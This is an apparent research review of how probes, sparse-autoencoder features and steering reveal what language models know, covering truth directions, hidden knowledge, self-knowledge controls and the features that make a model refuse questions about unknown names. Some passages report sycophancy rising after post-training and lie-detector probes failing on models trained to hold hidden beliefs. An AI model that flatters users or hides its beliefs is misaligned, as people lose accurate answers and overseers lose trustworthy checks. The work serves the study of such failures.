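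A direction that works for every kind of truth may also have little to do with the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the general direction came partly from sycophancy data, which has little bearing on factual recall.

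Truth probes have also done poorly as lie detectors in other recent tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the models' responses. Many probes failed, especially when right and wrong answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that probes perform much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

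### Truth directions after post-training

Post-training seems to separate sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood in a model's hidden states. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lies in base and post-trained versions of the same models. For the Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 before post-training to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

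The researchers suggest that this may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The two changes occur together, but the comparison doesn't show that one causes the other. A probe trained on facts was already unreliable for detecting sycophancy in the base models, and it is worse in the versions people use.

### Do models know more than they say?

Truth probes can also read a model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes work best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions answered by a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, a probe at the answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token and 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities.

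These probes rarely beat token probabilities on tasks they weren't trained on, unless the new task required similar skills. They also recognized some kinds of error much better than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to identify the pattern in those answers. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model mostly repeated one wrong answer. Semantic entropy and trained confidence scores are also worse at detecting these repeated errors.

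Using the probe to choose among the 30 answers improved accuracy, in some groups of questions by 30 to 40 percentage points. Those groups include questions that the model usually answered with the same wrong answer but occasionally got right. The most frequent answer to these questions is wrong by definition, so even a weak signal can produce a large gain. Still, the probe recovered right answers for which the model's output showed no preference.

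Gekhman and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement by defining knowledge as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which a score ranks the right answer higher. They call the knowledge external if the score uses only output probabilities, and internal if it uses hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external one. The researchers compared a linear probe with three external scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

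One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's candidate answers included two that counted as right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Score | Top-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
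| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

By this definition, Gemma's internal knowledge of the question is perfect. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. It would have rejected both right answers if used as a truth detector with a threshold of 0.5.

Across the three models, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than the best external measure in relative terms, so an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, where P(True) did unusually well. The practical benefit was smaller. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have risen to 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

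The gap shows that these hidden states contain information about correctness that the three external scores don't capture. Another external score might still capture it, since only the probe had labelled examples to learn from. The model is also given each candidate answer, so the probe measures something closer to recognition than recall, and a person may recognize a name they could never have recalled. The models had at most 9 billion weights, because the method required too many resources to test on larger ones.

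Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much apparent hidden knowledge is already visible in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from premises, and it answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. The "YES" score was always higher, but the difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold on this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. In the 8-billion-weight version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

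This is a good reason to distrust any claim of hidden knowledge based on comparing a probe with only the model's final answers. It doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they compare rankings, and moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. The tasks also differ, since the prompt contains everything needed to judge a logical conclusion, while the model has to recall the maker of the Volvo B58 from its weights.

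### "This is true" and "I know this"

A truth probe scores whether a statement is true, which is different from whether the model knows the answer to the underlying question. A model that has learned where Marie Curie was born can recognize that "Marie Curie was born in Madrid" is false, so the probe can give a low score even when the model knows the answer. If the model has no information about a botanist, it can't tell "The botanist was born in Ghent" from the same sentence with "Liège", but the probe still scores both. The probe's training data gives little indication of what those scores should be, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately used statements whose truth the models were very likely to know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes, so that it doesn't have to label every statement "true" or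 "false".

Comparing the scores of many candidate answers can help show whether a model has learned a fact. If "Ghent" scores far above every other town, the model probably has some information about the botanist, and if all the towns score about the same, it probably has none. Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question because a model may reject a wrong answer out of uncertainty, without knowing the right one. But the researchers supplied the candidates and made the comparison themselves. A model could contain all the information needed for that comparison and still answer "Ghent" without any signal that it was guessing.

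A separate signal for "I know this" would have to be present before the model answers. Orgad and colleagues placed a probe at the end of the question, before there was any statement whose truth it could read. On trivia, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76 in Mistral and 0.77 in Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 at the answer itself. The probe could be detecting knowledge of the particular fact, or only signs that the question is easy.

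## Control experiments on what a successful probe has detected

A probe that predicts right answers may have detected any of several things that usually accompany them. Models do better on easy questions, on events from before their training data ends, and when a name in the question is strongly associated with one answer. They also usually rate their right answers as right. These conditions tend to occur together in ordinary test data, so a high AUROC can't show which of them the probe depends on. A control experiment either holds the factor behind a rival explanation constant or uses cases where that explanation predicts the opposite result.

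### Signs of an easy question

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about films and 30 of 100 about botanists. A probe that detects only the topic, and gives every film question the same high score and every botanist question the same low one, has an AUROC of 0.75 on these 200 questions. Orgad and colleagues' trivia probe achieved about the same AUROC at the end of the question. But within either topic, the topic probe does no better than chance, because it detects nothing about the particular film or botanist.

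Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how predictive such cues are. They used a text-embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers summarizing its meaning. With 22.7 million weights, it is far too small to store many facts. They trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer each question correctly. Without access to LLaMA, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions. Some of the cues were crude. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so the form of the question alone predicts success. One answer key accepted only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct answer would have been marked wrong.

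On the set with the strongest cues, the researchers then used different topics for training and testing. The small model's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, while that of a probe on LLaMA's hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe's lead over the small model grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On a set that asked for longer explanations, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07. Seo and colleagues treat the lead as the model's self-awareness. This is generous, because the lead would also include any signs of difficulty that a tiny embedding model misses but a better-informed reader would notice.

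Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions from premises and tried to predict whether a model would succeed before it had written anything. In tests of transfer, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than every hidden-state probe.

### Two answers to the same question

Two answers to the same question share its difficulty, so a probe that ranks the right one higher must have detected something other than difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) made this comparison on logic puzzles with Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs each token through its layers four times. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's written reasoning, before the model had stated a conclusion. It predicted whether the final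 answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

Most of that advantage disappeared when Kirin added features of the question, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps, to the baseline's token probabilities. On 1,164 new puzzles, this baseline reached 0.681 and the probe reached 0.683. Combining the probe with the baseline gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

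The within-question comparison gave a clearer result. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. So the hidden states did contain information besides difficulty, but the text did too. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right. In most of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it may have detected reasoning that was about to stop too early. On school maths problems and on a second version of the model, Kirin could not distinguish the probe's within-question score from chance.

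This control doesn't work for a probe at the end of the question, because the hidden state there is the same whichever answer the model gives. Such a probe needs a baseline that captures the question's difficulty, and nobody can be sure that a baseline captures all of it.

### Facts from before the cutoff

Some question sets mix well-known older facts with events that happened after the model's training data ended. A probe can then predict errors by detecting that a question mentions a recent year. To separate errors from recent dates, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added 153 obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong actor. It correctly answered 62% of the well-known older questions, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events.

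Kazei compared a probe on the model's hidden states with classifiers given only the question's wording, topic and category. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier on the full set and 3.0 points more accurate on questions from before the cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions. All three differences were within the noise. The comparison is strict because the category label amounts to a human estimate of difficulty, but the results give little sign that this model's hidden states indicate which obscure facts it has learned.

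Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result. On balanced samples from two larger trivia sets, its probe beat the best question-based classifier by 21 to 25 points. On one of these sets, Qwen3-1.7B's probe led by only 4.4 points, and a larger Qwen model did about the same, so model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that post-training does. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 mention nothing similar. Three model families are too few to confirm this, but a probe result from one family is clearly a poor guide to results from another.

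Qwen's probe did much better at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a false answer on questions it failed, beating the question-based classifiers by 7.4 points. Kazei observes that the model itself produces the refusal, so its computation must encode it. Correctness also depends on the world, and a model need not represent it.

### Information that another model lacks

A test of privileged access needs a more demanding baseline, another language model of similar ability.

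Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no advantage for a model predicting its own success. They trained Llama3-70B to predict, from a multiple-choice question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were 77.6% accurate. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Llama answers 78.3% of such questions correctly on average, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, which makes the comparison less informative.

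A second result from the same paper is better evidence. The researchers trained one small model to predict success from the past answers of eight models, and others from the answers of one model each. On new answers from Llama3.1-8B, the predictor trained on eight models had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the one trained on Llama alone. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. Much of what predicts success must therefore be common to many models, such as whether the answer is plausible and which kinds of question models often get wrong.

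Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that agreement between models could also hide a private signal. Suppose Llama and Gemma are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. A probe that predicts Gemma's success from Gemma's hidden states will then also predict Llama's success on those 80. Researchers can use only the other 20 questions to test whether Llama's hidden states contain information that Gemma's lack.

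The researchers trained probes on hidden states at the end of the question in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over those of the best other model in predicting its success. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. On the factual questions where they disagreed, each model's own hidden states predicted its success better, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and question set. On the maths problems where they disagreed, a model's own hidden states still had no advantage.

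The factual advantage is real but small. In a second analysis, which added a 32-billion-weight model, the advantage for the original three models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Choosing the best layer raised it to between 0.030 and 0.081. The comparison also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any information in Gemma's hidden states about Gemma's own success now favors the wrong prediction. The result is good evidence that models have some information specific to themselves, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

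It makes sense that the advantage is absent in mathematics. Anyone who can follow a problem can see what makes it hard, but whether a model has stored an obscure botanist's birthplace depends on that model's training. On facts, the advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a memory.

This small advantage qualifies the earlier negative findings but doesn't overturn them. Seo and colleagues found a lead over a tiny text model, but another large model could probably match much of that lead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects one model's hallucinations from a different model's hidden states, but doesn't compare this with using the first model's own hidden states. Other kinds of self-knowledge may differ. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access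 to their own policies, but predicting how a model will behave is a different task from predicting whether it will be right.

Tests that ask models to report on their internal states need the same control. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict how strongly their hidden states favoured a remembered fact over a contradicting one in the prompt. A classifier did as well as Llama and better than Gemma, although it saw only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the conflict inside the model. Singh and colleagues add that passing such a test would still not establish introspection, because a hidden state can vary with a model's knowledge without representing anything about that knowledge.

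### Recall or truth

If the private signal comes from retrieving a memory, it may show only that the model retrieved something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by dividing errors into two kinds. In an associated hallucination, the wrong answer comes from an association the model has learned. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived and taught law, so a model might say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he taught. (The paper's own example of a right answer is that he studied in Chicago, which he didn't.) In an unassociated hallucination, the model has no such association to draw on, as when it has learned nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland.

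To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and record the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
2. Run it again with attention to the name blocked, so that information about Obama can't reach the position where the model produces its answer.
3. Measure how far the probabilities have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 if nothing changes and at most 0.69 in natural units. If there were only two possible answers and blocking cut the probability of one from 80% to 20%, it would be 0.19.
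4. Compare the result with the average for correct answers. A wrong answer with a larger shift counts as associated, and any other wrong answer as unassociated.

LLaMA-3-8B completed 12,293 prompts, giving 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
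|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The attention probe does poorly on associated errors partly because the researchers used attention to define the categories. That can't be the whole explanation, since the probability of the answer shows an even larger gap. The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. The threshold is an average, so some right answers also fall below it, and a small change in it would reclassify many errors.

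Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true. The probe at the last token scores 0.69 on associated errors, which is above chance but too low to rely on. A model that had learned from its training text that Curie was born in Kraków would presumably produce that error by the same process as a correct answer.

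Associated errors are also more common for names people are likely to ask about. For the least popular names, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular names, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

The same difference limits how well a model can learn to decline to answer. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on new questions of that kind only to 33%.

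Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar conclusion by planting associations in the training data. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a person's surname determined an attribute, such as birth city, with probability ρ, and the attribute was otherwise random. When ρ was 0, several detection methods worked well. As ρ rose towards 0.9, probes and confidence scores became much worse, and models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often. Models with a billion weights did no better than those with 100 million.

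High confidence is defensible when ρ is 0.9, because a guess based on the surname would usually be right. But the guess then looks the same as a memory of the individual. This resembles the earlier case of a model that gives "Warsaw" as the birthplace of every Polish scientist.

Wang and colleagues checked for the same pattern in larger models by grouping real factual questions according to how often the people and places in the question shared Wikipedia articles with those in the model's answer. GPT-5's stated confidence and output consistency rose with this overlap, even when its answers were wrong. In two open models with 20 and 30 billion weights, most detectors did barely better than chance on the group with the most overlap. Overlap is only a stand-in for association, and the groups may differ in other ways, but the trend matches what the planted surnames produced.

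### The model's opinion of its answer

A model's hidden states after an answer may also indicate whether the model will judge that answer correct if asked. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated this judgement from actual correctness in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each maths or film question, Lu sampled eight answers and kept one right and one wrong. Lu then asked the same model, in a separate turn, whether each answer was correct, and kept only confident judgements. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement. The table shows the four cases for the question "What is 14 × 14?"

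| Answer | Model's later judgement | Score if the probe follows truth | Score if the probe follows opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | correct | high | high |
| 196 | wrong | high | low |
| 197 | correct | low | high |
| 197 | wrong | low | low |

Most answers in ordinary data fall in the top and bottom rows, which cannot be used to tell the two kinds of probe apart. Lu therefore tested the probes on the middle rows, where truth and opinion conflict.

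The first probe was the simplest kind, the average hidden state of right answers minus that of wrong ones. Lu fitted it on maths and tested it on films, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected (AUROC for this reversed order was 0.57 to 0.87). Its scores followed the model's endorsements even though the training labels recorded only whether answers were right.

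Lu next computed a separate direction for each property. If μ stands for the average hidden state of each case in the table, numbered from the top, the two directions are

opinion = [(μ₁ − μ₂) + (μ₃ − μ₄)]/2

truth = [(μ₁ − μ₃) + (μ₂ − μ₄)]/2.

Each direction comes from comparing cases that differ in one property but are balanced on the other. On conflict cases from the other subject, the opinion direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The same pattern held on two multiple-choice sets and after controlling for answer length and probability.

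A truth direction that overlaps with the opinion direction can do worse than chance, because a stronger opinion signal outweighs the truth signal wherever the two conflict. The transfer that looked like evidence for a general truth direction in the previous section could therefore, in some cases, be the opinion signal transferring.

Lu chose unusual cases, questions on which the model was inconsistent and then confident about its verdicts, so the results don't show how often truth and opinion conflict in normal use. The results also concern directions computed from averages, and a probe trained on the conflict cases might find a better signal. But a hallucination detector is supposed to catch wrong answers that the model confidently endorses. The "opinion" might be no more than commitment to an answer, which Kumaran also found behind stated confidence.

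### What a convincing probe study must include

The test questions must not give away the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six popular hallucination datasets included the reference answer in the prompt. On one of them, a score that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. The paper then tested 22 detection methods on the two datasets in which models had answered freely. On one, two probes trained with labels reached about 0.91, while the methods that needed no labels were near chance. On the other, which checks summaries and answers against source passages, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

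Labels and cut-off points need checking too. Villuri and colleagues found that grading by matching keywords made hidden states look informative, because such grades depend partly on an answer's wording. When two strong language models graded more strictly, the share of answers marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and measures of the visible text beat probes of a 4-billion-weight model's hidden states by 12 to 13 percentage points. Kirin found that an earlier test of prediction "before the answer" did not test this, because in 56% of the responses the model had already stated the correct conclusion before the line where it was supposed to give its answer.

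The study then needs a baseline with access to everything except the hidden states, including the question's text, topic and difficulty. Shuffling the labels is a further check. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the success rate depended on where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from. The researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained a second set of probes on them. These control probes could still learn which positions had higher success rates, but nothing about individual cases. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen. In the example of films and botanists, one would shuffle the labels within each topic.

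A study should report results separately for associated and unassociated errors, as Cheang and colleagues recommend, and for wrong answers that the model endorses, not only an average over all errors. A claim of privileged access also needs a comparison with another capable model on questions where the two models differ. None of the studies described here applies all of these controls, so it is uncertain how much of a probe's success reflects knowledge of a particular fact, though the share is probably small in most of the models tested.

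Even a probe that passed every test would not show whether the model uses what the probe detects. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B both ways along its correctness direction and found similar effects, mostly on the same few borderline questions. By contrast, steering along the refusal direction reliably changed how the model began its answers.

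## Interventions on the features that mark a name as known

Kazei's refusal direction changes how Qwen3-1.7B begins an answer, but it doesn't explain why the model refuses one question and attempts another. One plausible reason is that the model recognizes the names in some questions but not others. Researchers have found signals for known and unknown names in several models, and they can raise or lower them to test whether the model's refusals change.

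### Features for known and unknown names

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each one helps to represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates the whole hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction called a feature, each a is that feature's strength in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the number of active features, so most strengths are zero. The autoencoder Kazei used describes each hidden state with 50 of 32,768 features. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and they can test that interpretation by steering along the feature's direction.

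*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear evidence that such features affect refusals. The researchers took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested Gemma 2 models on facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

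The researchers then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. For each type of name, they scored a feature by taking the share of known names that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown names that did. For example, a feature active on 85% of known films and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.80 on films. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, which rules out a feature that works only for films. They chose a feature for unknown names in the same way. The known-name feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

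In ordinary web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with the probability of the token (at most 0.07 in three models). This suggests that they don't just detect that an unfamiliar name is an unlikely sequence of tokens. But the features were far from perfect. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, Gemma 2 2B's unknown-name feature was active for only 53%, and its known-name feature was active for 6%.

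The researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost 100% of the time for all four types of name, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Changing the weights so that the model could no longer write along this feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. Raising the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had declined to discuss, but on average it reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals at all. The evidence that the unknown-name feature causes refusals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the known-name feature prevents them.

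These pushes were also very strong, about twice the size of the hidden state. Kazei tried weaker ones on the same model, using a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. Pushes no larger than the hidden state turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

The features also affect recall. In later layers, some of the model's attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) copy facts from the name to the position where the answer begins, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and raising the known-name feature increased it. Steering the model towards refusal may therefore also prevent it from recalling a fact it has stored.

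Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but intervening on them also changed refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model learned to distinguish known from unknown names during pretraining, and that post-training connected this distinction to refusing.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the model from 30 million features and used it to map which features activate or suppress others. They then checked the map by changing those features in the real model.

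Haiku doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave it the start of a plain sentence about the sport he plays, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a question to the assistant, it apologized and answered that it had no record of him. The map shows that this apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that mark the text as a conversation with an assistant activate this group by default, and "unknown name" features strengthen it further.

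Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him. These activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model then answers "basketball." On this account, the model refuses by default unless something familiar prevents it, so it doesn't have to detect that it lacks an answer.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not name one. Asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features directly.

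| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | raise "known answer" | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | lower "known answer" | sometimes answers with a word like "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | raise "unknown name" | still no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | raise "known answer" | invents an answer |
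| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | lower "known answer" substantially | eventually refuses |

Four of the five results fit the map, but the third doesn't, and Lindsey and colleagues report that they generally had to push the features far beyond their natural strength. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The evidence for a default refusal in Haiku is good, but it comes from too few prompts to show how often that default decides the outcome.

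### Recognition without refusal

Later work confirms that recognizing a name can control whether a model refuses, but shows that in many models it doesn't. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction while asking about Polish names. Reducing familiarity raised the refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and increasing it lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to 0%. This is stronger evidence than Ferrando and colleagues had for the known-name feature, because steering worked fully both ways.

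In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested Polish models called Bielik with famous, obscure and invented names. Of the twelve models in the study, only Gemma-4-12B refused without steering. Linear probes at the end of the question separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all four Bielik models. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models refused only twice. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar divide among the models it tested for name recognition, some of which refused often while others always produced a confident biography.

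Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit the pattern of default refusal either. It seems to answer by default and refuse when a question looks recent. Kazei found that all 147 questions the model refused were about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the obscure older questions, although it got most of them wrong.

Kazei also found a Qwen feature that was active in every refusal and promoted openings such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering toward it made the first word of such an opening the most likely first word for all 30 wrong answers tested, but only about a third of the replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the hidden state had about the same effect. Steering away from refusal mostly turned refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had not been blocking correct answers.

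Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They studied Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Ferrando and colleagues had found the largest effects. A probe separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. One feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change the refusal rate. Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting an unknown name and acting on it are separate abilities.

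The two results may differ because the teams intervened in different layers. Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in the middle layers, and two of the heads that copy facts from the name are in layers 18 and 20. The feature that Galeone and colleagues amplified is in layer 22, so changing it could not affect what those heads had already copied. If this explanation is right, their result shows that a feature can record unfamiliarity too late to influence the answer, but it isn't evidence that features in earlier layers have no influence.

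### Choosing a vaguer answer

When a name is unfamiliar, a less specific answer can be as honest as a refusal. Someone who doesn't know which town the Belgian botanist came from can still say that he was born in Belgium. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) calls this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as they can without saying more than they know.

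They tested Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check samples of their names against it. Real names typically appeared hundreds of times, while the invented ones hardly ever appeared. A probe at the last token of the name separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than two billion weights. A second probe, placed just before the completion, predicted whether the model would give a specific answer or a general one.

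The models did not combine the two kinds of information. They overwhelmingly gave specific answers about details such as birthplaces and company headquarters, whether the name was real or invented. The smaller models assigned a higher probability to a correct general completion than to a wrong specific one. The larger models did the reverse, and more context about the person strengthened this preference.

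Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information needed to fall back on a more general answer but no policy for using it. The theory of training predicts this for base models. Some of the general completions were phrases like "his birthplace". "Allan Peiper was born in his birthplace" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a low probability for that sentence is weak evidence about whether a model can be cautious. A fairer test would use an assistant trained to give true answers, which might learn to say "Belgium" when it can't recall the town.

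### Familiarity or self-knowledge

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features they found are a form of self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about its own abilities, though they add that this self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts. Lindsey and colleagues also see signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits. But the features may only indicate that a name is familiar, and a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact a user wants.

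In the Bielik models, recognizing a name is clearly different from being able to answer questions about the person. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it didn't give fully correct answers about any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest, with 11 billion, managed this for 19. The grading was harsh, since all five sampled answers had to be right and some failures came from answers cut off by a length limit. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6 and 33. A model that answered whenever it recognized the name would still make many mistakes, especially if it were small.

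Some of the signal is present before the model retrieves any information about the name. In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues could tell invented names from real ones with 83% accuracy from the magnitude of the name's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer processes it.

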